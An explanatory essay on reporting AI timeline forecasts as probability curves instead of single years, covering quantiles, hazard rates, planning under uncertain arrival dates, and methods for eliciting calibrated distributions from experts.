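# Reporting forecasts of AI timelines and intervention effects as functions rather than single values

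## What does it mean to forecast with a function?

Most forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are about either when AI will reach a stated milestone or what difference an action such as a grant, a law or a delay will make. The first kind is called a timeline. The milestone is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, though nearly every forecaster defines it a little differently.

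A point forecast is a single value, such as 2030 for the arrival of AGI or forty for the number of researchers a grant will train. A forecaster can instead give a function, which assigns an output to every value of some input. For example, she might state the probability that AGI will exist by each year up to 2100, or the results she expects from each possible budget. She can draw the function, tabulate it or write it as a program that anyone can run. A point forecast is easier to remember, but it leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty, which often spans decades for AI timelines.

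### Distributions, cumulative curves and forecasts that depend on an input

The simplest forecast in function form is a probability distribution over one unknown quantity, which need not be a date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project asked how much AI tools already speed up programmers at the leading AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was a factor of 2, with 1.04 as something like a lower bound. The speed-up has a true value today, so the distribution expresses only his uncertainty about it.

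When the unknown quantity is the date T of an event, forecasters often draw a cumulative curve, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which gives the probability that the event has happened by date t. The curve never falls, because an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2035. It may level off below 100%, and the remaining gap is the probability that the event never happens.

Forecasts of an action's effects need a different kind of function, one that returns a whole distribution for each value of an input, such as a budget, a year or a person's age. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modelled a rule that would make AI companies wait before using a new model to build its successors. He projected that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by a median of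 about two months. Each median summarizes a wide distribution of possible delays.

### Kokotajlo's curve of early 2026

The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn from a real forecast. In January 2026, Kokotajlo published a probability distribution for the arrival of what his group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed this distribution in March 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay in favour of wide distributions. The example is out of date, since Kokotajlo has revised his view several times and by November 2026 expected TED-AI much earlier.

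The density of a distribution over dates is the slope of the cumulative curve, or how much probability falls on each short stretch of time. Its highest point is the mode, here the most likely single year. Kokotajlo's mode for TED-AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then.

A quantile is the date at which F reaches a given probability. Kokotajlo's 10% quantile fell in 2027. His 50% quantile, the median, fell in December 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group wrote that post partly because newspapers had compared its old modes with its new medians. His 90% quantile fell somewhere after 2050. The range from the 10% to the 90% quantile is the 80% interval. Kokotajlo's is very lopsided, starting three to four years before the median and ending around twenty or more years after it.

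Ord also divided the probability among American presidential terms. This gives several points on the cumulative curve, which can be used to calculate the hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Term | Probability of arrival during the term | Cumulative probability at its end | Probability of no arrival before it starts | Hazard rate for the term |
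|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 100% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | 72% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | 37% | 35% |
| All later terms | 24% | up to 100% | 24% | – |

The hazard rate of 49% is 35 divided by 72, the share of the remaining probability that falls in that term. Density and hazard can move in opposite directions. The current term had about three years left when Kokotajlo made his forecast, so its 28% comes to a little over 9 percentage points a year. The next term's 35% comes to just under 9, so the density falls slightly. The hazard rises from roughly 10% a year to roughly 15% because less probability remains by 2029, then drops back to about 10% a year in the mid-2030s. Read as a belief about the world, this means Kokotajlo thought that TED-AI was especially likely to arrive around 2030 if it hadn't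 already, and that a world without it in 2033 would probably be one where progress had met some obstacle.

The table also shows a weakness of the mode, which is that it depends on the width of the intervals. The most likely single year is 2028, which falls in the current presidential term, but the most likely term is the next one, even though both results come from the same belief. Quantiles do not have this problem, which is one reason forecasters tend to summarize a curve with a few of them.

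In August 2026, for instance, Lifland and colleagues each gave 10%, 50% and 90% dates for Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's dates were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Brendan Halstead's were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050, and Eli Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Kokotajlo and Halstead gave the same 10% date, but their 50% dates were fourteen months apart and their 90% dates almost twenty years apart, so they disagreed mostly about what happens if automation does not come soon.

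Statisticians use the word "functional" for a rule that gets one number out of a whole distribution, such as the median, the mode or the mean. In their usage, forecasting a functional means forecasting a summary such as the median, not giving the forecast as a function.

### The mean, and the possibility of "never"

The mean is the average of all possible arrival dates, each weighted by its probability. When a distribution has a long right tail, the mean is sensitive to the dates in that tail. Kokotajlo's published figures do not determine the mean, because the last 10% of his probability might lie around 2060 on average, or around 2160. The later date would make the mean ten years later without changing the mode, the median or the 80% interval.

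If there is any chance that the event never happens, the mean fails altogether. Let T now count the years from today. For a waiting time of this kind the mean equals the area between the cumulative curve and the 100% line:

E[T] = ∫ (1 − F(t)) dt, taken from 0 to infinity.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% probability that AGI never arrives. Her F then never exceeds 95%, so the gap between F and 100% is always at least 5%, and the area of that gap is infinite however soon she expects AGI in the other 95% of cases.

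The writer of an April 2026 post, *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, had assumed that a "two-year timeline" referred to the mean, but then noticed that a forecast has no finite mean if it allows that AGI may never come, perhaps because another catastrophe happens first or governments ban it indefinitely. The mean is infinite if "never" is treated as a date at infinity, and undefined if it is treated as no date at all.

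People who still name a year must therefore mean some other statistic, if they mean one at all. It could be a conditional mean, the average over only the cases in which AGI arrives. The post's author guesses that most people mean the median. The forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold use the median where they define their terms, as do the research group Epoch AI and the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Other sources report a different percentile, such as the 90th.

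A forecast has a median as long as the probability of "never" is below 50%, but that probability still affects the median. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 80% of ever arriving has a median of 2045. If she leaves out the 20% of cases in which AGI never arrives, she divides every point on her curve by 0.8, so the 40% at 2035 becomes 50% and her conditional median is 2035. She could honestly report either year. Speakers could remove this ambiguity with very little effort by following the post's suggestion to name their statistic and mention any sizeable probability of "never".

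### What an uneventful year does to the curve

A cumulative curve needs revision as time passes, even when nothing happens. Suppose that date s has come and the event has not. All the probability that the forecaster had placed before s is now gone, and what remains has to add up to 100% again. By the ordinary rule for conditional probability,

F(t | not by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

A forecaster might give an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If it has not happened by the end of 2027, her probability that it happens by the end of 2030 falls to (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 44%. Her median moves from the end of 2030 to the later date at which her original curve reached 55%, even though she has learned only that the event has not happened yet.

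The same arithmetic gives a larger shift for Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve. If the current presidential term ended without TED-AI and he learned nothing else, his new median would be the 64% quantile of the old curve. That curve was at 63% in January 2033, so his median would move from December 2030 to shortly after January 2033. Three years without TED-AI would push his median back by about two years, and the median wait would shrink only from five years to four.

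How the median wait changes over time depends on the hazard rate. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the median wait is 6.6 years, and it is still 6.6 years after a decade without the event. A forecaster with this view can keep naming a year about six and a half years away without contradicting themselves. The wait shrinks if the hazard rises over time and grows if it falls.

The formula accounts only for the fact that the event has not occurred, but each year also brings other evidence. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the forecaster lowered his probability of full automation of AI research before 2028, mainly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had earlier thought quite plausible. He also saw a reasonable case that the same year's data made automation by 2033 more likely, since a fast trend had held up, but he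 judged that the reasons for lengthening his timeline outweighed it.

Non-occurrence by itself can only lower the probability of arrival by any given date. It can never raise it. This gives a simple test for a forecaster's record: moves towards later dates may be due partly to the calendar, while moves towards earlier dates must have another cause. Kokotajlo's record contains both. By the reckoning of the AI Futures Project, his median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, and then climbed to December 2030 by January 2026. (The figure for 2018 is a rough reconstruction from a single point, 30% by 2040. A constant hazard rate would turn that point into a median of about 2061, so the shape that one assumes for the rest of the curve matters a good deal.)

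Forecasts have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the group's TED-AI medians forward by about a year and a half. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author. The January curve from Kokotajlo, one of those authors, had implied a chance of 10–27%. Their largest reason was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

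### The milestone and the conditions

A forecast curve is only as clear as the definition of the event it forecasts. Ord's essay for Forethought compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers who see the cloud from the valley can sensibly plan for poor visibility inside it, but as they climb through thickening mist they can't say exactly when they entered. He concludes that terms such as AGI are useful from a distance and become less useful as the boundary gets near. This seems right for planning, but the unclear boundary makes it harder to decide later whether a forecast came true.

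Vague labels also make it hard to compare people's forecasts. Ord's median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's is 2032, for AI that learns on the job as readily as a person in any white-collar work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has named 2045 for the full automation of remote work. This thirteen-year spread comes partly from disagreement about the future and partly from disagreement about what to count, and readers can't separate the two using the medians alone. thezvi's November 2026 newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time* lists other events for which people give timelines, including the loss of any human ability to change course, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction.

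More exact definitions help, but they raise further questions. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked whether TED-AI had to match expert mechanical engineers, including at visual and spatial tasks. The reply was that it did, so a 50% chance of TED-AI by July 2029 meant a 50% chance of an AI that could design a complex machine with hundreds of parts as well as an expert could. Another reader asked how anyone would recognise Automated Coder, since there might be no clear point at which companies would rather lose their engineers than their AI. The milestone depends on a choice that no company may ever have to make, so an outsider would have to infer what companies would choose.

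A curve also depends on its author's assumptions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its curves described what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. The group's supplementary materials implied an adjustment for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

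The two readings can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance by 2030 at full speed, a 20% chance under a government slowdown, and even odds of a slowdown. Her overall probability for 2030 is the weighted average, 40%. The full-speed curve also excludes an indefinite ban, which is one of the main reasons for giving any probability to "never". Some of the difference between Kokotajlo's January curve and the group's November figures may therefore come from the changed assumption rather than from new evidence about AI.

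## What does a decision lose when the curve is reduced to one year?

Even when a forecast has a clear milestone and clear conditions, a single date that summarizes it fairly can lead a planner to a bad decision. The decision analyst Max Henrion, in *Catching a plane example and EVIU*, shows this with a traveller who is unsure how long she will need to get from home to the gate. If she assumes every stage of the journey will take its median time, she should leave 80 minutes before departure. She then expects to waste no time, but has about a 50% chance of missing the plane. If she averages over the possible journey times instead, she should leave around 110 minutes before departure. Missing a flight is far worse than waiting an extra half hour, and the median doesn't account for that difference.

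Henrion calls the average gain from the better plan the expected value of including uncertainty. More generally, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ p(t) × v(a, t),

where p(t) is the probability that the event happens at date t and v(a, t) is what the action achieves if it does. Someone who plans around a single date looks at v for that date only. How much she loses depends on v as much as on the width of her curve.

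### Ord's case for planning across the range

Toby Ord applied this way of thinking to AI in his essay for Forethought, starting from the disagreement among experts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses might come by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. At the other end, Ege Erdil's median is 2045. Anyone who holds a narrow range has to think that equally well-informed people outside it are very unlikely to be right, but Ord thinks one's peers turn out to have the better view about half the time.

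Many of these experts hold wide distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew a curve for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected that year, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide. Ord concludes that most people should have a broad distribution too. His own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

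The argument is convincing for someone with no special evidence, but following it probably gives a curve that is a little too wide, because Amodei and Erdil were forecasting different things. A mixture of curves for different milestones will usually be wider than a sensible curve for any one of them.

A wide curve matters for planning only if the best action depends on the date, which is why Ord divides Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve by presidential term. The most likely term, the next one, has only 35% of the probability, so a planner who treats that term as certain ignores the other 65%. The planner also ignores how different the world could be at other dates. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main techniques will probably be the same as now. By 2035, a burst bubble may have removed some of those companies, and export controls may have pushed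 China to build a strong chip industry of its own.

Governments can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, since Ord expects it to last until the event is almost here, and they shouldn't just pick the date that suits them. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he gives the example of a town near a volcano. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and it also needs to start on earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption is ten years away. A mayor who planned for only one date would make only one of these preparations.

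Ord's simplest calculation is about whether to write another book. He allows about five years from planning a book to its having real influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If he used a single date for transformative AI, he would have to count all of that value if the date was more than five years away and none of it if the date was sooner.

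Newer forecasts would make the discount larger. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. But they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which leaves a 35–65% chance that it arrives later or never. By their estimates, a plan that works only if TED-AI arrives in 2027 is still a large gamble.

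### A master's degree, weighed by date

A career choice shows how the answer can change as the forecast becomes more detailed. In *Timelines to what?*, a post for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tlevin (2026) imagines someone choosing between a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 and an entry-level policy job she could start straight away. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

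Suppose she treats the median forecast, the end of 2033, as a deadline. Without the degree, she works for seven years at 1 unit a year and achieves 7 units. With it, she works for five years at 1.4 units a year and also achieves 7. When tlevin replaces the median with a distribution, the degree comes out narrowly ahead, because there may be useful working years after 2033.

The correction is larger with Kokotajlo's January curve. If she stops counting at his median of December 2030, she gets 4 units from working and 2.8 from the degree, so the degree looks 30% worse. If she instead weights each year by the probability that TED-AI has not yet arrived, interpolating linearly between Ord's figures for presidential terms, she gets roughly 5.1 and 4.8, so the degree looks only about 6% worse.

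Both versions assume that her work stops mattering once transformative AI arrives. tlevin doubts this, since people will make many of the decisions that shape AI's effects some years before or after any given milestone. The post therefore replaces arrival dates with "decision importance", the share of all important decisions that falls in each period. The distribution of these shares comes from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and is noticeably later than his forecasts of AI's capabilities.

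The post then adds leverage, which is how much difference one person's work makes in a given period. It counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. The fourth column shows importance multiplied by leverage, scaled so that the results total 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Importance adjusted for leverage | Effect of the degree |
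|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | she loses all of it |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | she gains 40% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | she gains 40% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | none |

If the student counts only importance, she gives up 15 points by being away before 2029 and gains 0.4 × 45 = 18 afterwards, so the degree is the better choice. If she also counts leverage, she gives up 44 points and gains 0.4 × 43, or about 17, so the degree is much the worse choice. Her beliefs about when AI will arrive are the same in both calculations, but the value of acting at each date is different. She has to multiply the date distribution by this second function before she can compare her options.

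tlevin warns that the leverage figures may be completely wrong. They are a crude reuse of answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024. Fortunately the student doesn't need them to be exact. She loses 15 points times the early multiplier and gains 18, so the job wins with any multiplier above 1.2. The multiplier for the years after 2036 has no effect on her choice at all, because the degree makes no difference by then.

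A weaker assumption in the sum is that work affects only decisions made in the same period. Research from 2027 might well influence a decision in 2031, which would strengthen the case for starting now. A degree whose benefits lasted beyond 2036 would gain only about 22 points on the adjusted weights, against the 44 lost.

### Is work worth more if AI comes soon?

The leverage weighting is also the main objection to the practical side of Ord's essay. One can accept his wide curve and still think that most people should concentrate on short timelines, because their work counts for more if AI comes soon. tlevin takes from Greenblatt the arguments that few people are working on the problem now, and that world leaders and many others will probably join in if there is time. The work is also easier to aim well in that case, since we probably know which companies will build AI and roughly how.

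In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney adds that people can switch from short-term plans to longer ones more easily than the other way round. He tentatively suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timeline, but calls this very simplistic. On Kokotajlo's January curve, that would be early 2029, almost two years before the median.

Some of the considerations Delaney lists depend on how dangerous one thinks AI is, so two people with the same date distribution could have reason to work on different timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to lie in unusually short timelines and should work on those, while someone who thinks it is very likely may expect humanity to survive mainly where timelines are long and should work on those instead.

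Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the assumption that leverage always falls with time. It compares worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without one, which may also depend on the date. On a scale where 1 is a near-best future, Mia Taylor rated the future without a takeover at 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14 for the three dates, and Will MacAskill rated it at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. They worried that power would become extremely concentrated if AI comes very soon, and that authoritarian governments would gain influence if it comes late.

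Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates differ in level by a factor of three to five, but the choice between dates depends only on the ratio of each date's value to the other's. Success in the 2035 world is worth 29% more than in the 2027 world on Taylor's numbers, and 54% more on MacAskill's. A person should therefore aim at 2027 only if she could reduce the risk by at least that much more in the 2027 world. According to the note, this is plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once, but less so for funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well so quickly. How fast a funder should spend is a problem of the same form. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, the note's conclusion leans towards 2045.

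These are rough guesses, and according to the note, the same people might have ranked the dates differently on another day. They weaken the case for a large early multiplier, but not enough to favor the master's degree. If tlevin's factor of 3 covers only the amount of risk that one person can remove, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 leaves about 2, still well above the 1.2 at which the job becomes the better choice.

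In his reply in Wiblin, Ord acknowledges that short-term work has real advantages but asks how much good a slower project could do. A five-year project might lose a fifth, or even half, of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but it would still be the better choice if it could otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as short-term work.

This is compatible with tlevin's weights. Someone who spends until the end of 2032 on a project gives up 68 points and can make up for them only from the remaining 32, so the project has to make her a little over three times as effective from then on. A 40% improvement is far too small, but a tenfold one is more than enough. Much of the disagreement about short and long timelines is therefore about how much good slow projects do, which no timeline forecast can settle.

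Ord may be too generous about the payoff from starting an organisation. His best example is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he credits them with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But most new organisations never grow that large, and someone deciding whether to start one has to average over the failures too.

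He also points out that a person who spends four years on a project that AI then makes obsolete will feel foolish, but may still have made the best choice given what she knew. For the same reason, he doesn't want everyone to hedge individually. He would rather have some people do work that can produce results now and others spend a decade building institutions, so that the community as a whole is prepared for the full range of dates on the curve.

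### When one number is enough

Campaigners for a pause in AI development sometimes object instead that people spend too much effort on timelines. If an intervention is good whether AI is two years away or twenty, its supporters gain little from a better forecast, and a plan that changes with every update was probably too fragile already.

If one action is best at every date that has any real probability, it is best for the whole curve, and any date in the range will do for planning. Decision theorists call this the sure-thing principle. It holds only if the action doesn't change the probabilities, but a pause is meant to change the dates, so its supporters have to compare the curve with a pause to the curve without one. Some choices within their campaign also depend on the date. For example, backing a candidate for a junior office is worth more in Forethought's 2035 and 2045 worlds than in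 its 2027 world, because the candidate needs time to reach higher office.

A single number is also enough when the payoff changes by the same amount for every year of delay. If a safety programme costs $10 million a year until AGI arrives, its expected cost is $10 million times the mean waiting time, whatever the shape of the curve. Forecasters usually publish the median, but this calculation requires the mean, and it fails if AGI may never arrive.

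The mean also suffices when the cost of a mistake grows with its square. Let d be the date for which someone prepares and T the date on which AI arrives. Then

E[(d − T)²] = (d − E[T])² + Var(T).

The variance, Var(T), measures how spread out the dates are, and her choice of d can't change it, so the best d is the mean, E[T], whether the curve is narrow or wide. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon and Henri Theil established a version of this result for plans that unfold over time, which QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* describes. If the loss is quadratic and the system changes linearly, a planner can work out her best policy as though she knew the future, then replace the unknown values with her forecasts. More uncertainty raises her expected loss but doesn't change the policy. Thomas Sargent and a co-author found that a planner who distrusts her model can keep the same policy and feed it forecasts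 from a deliberately distorted model.

Few decisions about AI have costs this symmetrical, since being unprepared is usually much worse than being ready too soon. But if each year of lateness has one fixed cost, L, and each year of being early has another, E, a single quantile is still enough. Preparing for a date one year later costs L more if AI has already arrived by then and saves E if it hasn't. At the best date these balance, so

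F(d) = E / (E + L).

If being a year late is as bad as being a year early, the best year to plan around is the median. Delaney's 30th percentile is right for someone who loses about 2.3 times as much from being a year late as from being a year early. Delaney recommends that people at AI companies concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they agree on every date. On this account, the two groups differ in how much they lose from being late or early, so they should plan around different quantiles of the same curve.

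## How is a distribution elicited from a person?

Planning around the 30% quantile of a timeline requires a probability distribution, and few people have a complete one in mind. To elicit a distribution, an interviewer, a questionnaire or software collects a handful of numerical answers about what the person believes and joins them into a curve. The result therefore depends partly on the person and partly on how the questions are asked.

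### Fixing the probability or fixing the date

A point on a cumulative curve pairs a date with a probability, and an interviewer can fix either one and ask for the other. A fixed-probability question might be "In how many years will there be a 10% chance that this has happened?" The answer is a quantile, and three quantiles, usually at 10%, 50% and 90%, outline a curve. A fixed-year question might be "What is the chance that this will have happened within 20 years?"

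An interviewer can ask quantile questions as bets. He looks for a year where the expert is equally willing to bet on "earlier" or "later", which is her median. He then asks her to suppose that the event comes before that year and to split the earlier half in the same way, which gives the 25% quantile. Doing the same for the later half gives the 75% quantile. The expert only has to judge whether two outcomes are equally likely, but an error in the median also shifts both quartiles.

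Asking for probabilities at fixed dates spares the expert from working out the year by which the chance reaches 10%. The dates also give her a hint, because a person who sees 10, 20 and 50 years on a form may conclude that sensible answers lie in that range.

The two kinds of question are interchangeable for a forecaster with a settled curve. If the curve passes through 50% in 2040, the forecaster will answer "2040" when asked for the year at which the probability reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the probability by 2040. Three answers of either kind still leave gaps, especially beyond the 90% point, and an analyst who fits a curve through them fills those gaps with the analyst's own assumptions.

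### Chips, group sessions and sliders

In the roulette method, the expert places chips on a grid to show how likely each outcome is. For example, an analyst might divide the possible arrival dates of AGI into bins and give the expert 20 chips, each representing a 5% probability. The expert puts 4 chips on the years up to 2029, 6 on 2030–2034, 3 on 2035–2039, 3 on the 2040s, 2 on the rest of the century and 2 on "later or never". The analyst adds up the chips from left to right to get a cumulative curve, which reaches 20% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2034 and 90% by the end of 2099.

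The expert can see the shape of her belief as she builds it and move chips that look wrong. But the grid limits what she can express. With 20 chips she can't give any bin a 1% chance, and a wide bin can end up with a tall pile because it covers more values.

Some evidence suggests that drawing a distribution helps people report it accurately. In 2014 Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild showed people a series of numbers, so the correct distribution was known, and asked them to report it. Some people laid out the whole distribution in a simple graphical tool, and others stated averages and quantiles directly. Averages and quantiles calculated from the graphical answers were more accurate than those stated directly, both for individuals and for groups. However, the participants were reporting numbers they had just seen, which is much easier than forecasting AI.

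The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a protocol for a small group of experts with a facilitator. The experts begin with a shared dossier of evidence and a practice question. Each then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by either a median and quartiles or a layout of chips. Starting with the extremes discourages experts from settling on a favourite value and adjusting too little from it.

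The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, shows all the curves to the group and asks the experts to explain their differences. The group then agrees on a single set of judgements, which are supposed to describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so nobody has to give up their own view. The facilitator fits a curve to these judgements and tells the group some of what it implies, such as a 5% chance before 2028, until the group accepts the curve. A session can take much of a day for a few quantities, which rules this method out for surveys of thousands of people.

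Forecasting platforms use a simpler method. On Metaculus, a forecaster facing a question about a date can drag handles that set the centre of a smooth curve and its spread on each side. She can add a second curve with its own weight if she thinks the event will come either soon or much later, and she can leave some probability beyond the end of the question's range. The platform stores the complete curve, but the forecaster may have thought about only two or three features of it, so the shape of its far tail can depend more on the software's family of curves than on her judgment.

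The big surveys of AI researchers don't have this kind of feedback. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI typed numbers into text fields and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to them. Without that feedback, some mistakes that a slider would prevent get through. For example, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, excluded 12 respondents to a 2019 survey because their cumulative probabilities didn't rise over time.

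### How often do stated intervals contain the truth?

Psychologists test elicitation with questions that have known answers, such as the year of an invention. They ask for a range that the person is 90% sure contains the answer, then count how often it does. They usually find that the ranges are too narrow, which is called overprecision.

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran the classic test of whether people's intervals are too narrow with Harvard students in the late 1960s. In one set of 1,000 answers, the truth fell outside the students' 98% intervals 426 times, compared with the expected 20 or so. Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent this overconfidence. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from senior finance executives over ten years, and the executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only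 36% of the time.

The distribution a person gives depends a good deal on how the request is worded. In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people were less overconfident when they gave a low and a high estimate in answer to separate questions than when they gave a single range, and less overconfident still when they also gave a median. Even so, the intervals in some of their experiments were only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

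Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen found in 2005 that people gave ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level they were asked for. When the researchers asked how sure people were of their own "90%" intervals, the answer could be 50% or less. So part of the problem may be that people ignore the requested confidence level and give a range that seems informative.

Experts do better when they can choose the confidence level for their range themselves. In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues asked 79 epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit, a best guess and then their confidence that the range would contain the truth. After the researchers rescaled the ranges to 80% intervals, 68% contained the truth. That is far better than 36%, although the tasks were different. In direct comparisons, this four-step format did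 moderately better than the ordinary three-point format, but the confidence interval for the difference came close to zero.

In the comparison most directly relevant to AI timelines, a group led by Anders Winman and Peter Juslin showed in 2004 that overconfidence almost vanished when people judged the probability of a range chosen by the experimenter instead of producing a range for a given probability. Their tentative explanation was that people recall a few relevant cases and treat them as typical. On average, the share of a small sample that falls inside a given range matches the population's share, but the sample's spread is too narrow. For example, the range from the lowest to the highest of four randomly drawn cases covers on average only 60% of the population.

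If the same holds for dates, fixed-probability questions should give curves that are too narrow, and fixed-year questions should give wider ones.

### Feedback, SPIES and seed questions

In 2010, Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge introduced Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), a method for reducing overprecision. Researchers divide the entire range of possible values into intervals, and respondents give a probability for each, with a total of 100%. The researchers compute a 90% interval from the answers. In three experiments, these intervals were markedly less overprecise than the ones people gave when asked for a 90% interval directly. People who had used SPIES first also gave better conventional intervals, which suggests that it made them consider values they would otherwise have skipped. For a question about AGI, SPIES would make every respondent assign a probability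 to "after 2100" and "never".

Feedback also helps, but only partly. Alpert and Raiffa showed some of their students how badly they had done and gave them a second set of questions. The share of true values outside the 98% intervals fell from 34% to 19%, when it should have been 2%. In the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments on world events, a course of less than an hour made forecasters 6–11% more accurate than an untrained group. But those forecasts were mostly probabilities for yes-or-no questions that resolved within months. An AGI forecaster gets no feedback on her 90% date for decades, so she has to practise on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

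Roger Cooke's method leaves the experts as they are and measures how far each can be trusted. Every expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the quantities of interest and also for a set of seed questions, usually ten or more from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The three quantiles divide the possible values into four regions, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares over N seed questions, and p₁ to p₄ the ideal ones, the analyst computes

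2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and finds how likely a value at least this large would be for a well-calibrated expert, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. Three true values fall below her 5% quantile, two between that and her median, two between her median and her 95% quantile, and three above her 95% quantile. Her 90% intervals therefore contain four of the ten true values. The formula gives 15.0, and a calibrated expert would do this badly only about once in 500 tries. The analyst would give her little or no weight in the combined forecast. Most experts in such studies fail the test at the usual 5% level. Abigail Colson and Cooke found that weighting experts by seed performance beat equal weighting on held-out questions in 26 of 33 studies.

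AI surveys have done only a little of this. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey at three AI conferences that included four calibration questions about the next few years, such as whether OpenAI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. The answers could show whether a researcher was generally too bold about near events, but not whether her intervals for 50 years ahead were wide enough.

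### Two framings of the same AI question

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is in effect a large experiment on elicitation. The first round, in 2016, had 352 respondents from two machine learning conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked some of them fixed-year questions and others fixed-probability questions. The two are logically equivalent, but respondents answered them differently. The researchers found no clear guidance on which was more accurate, so they averaged the two sets of answers.

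Later rounds of the survey kept both framings. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, each respondent randomly gets one framing and keeps it throughout, to reduce confusion. The team also had test respondents think aloud as they answered, so careless drafting of the questions probably doesn't explain what follows.

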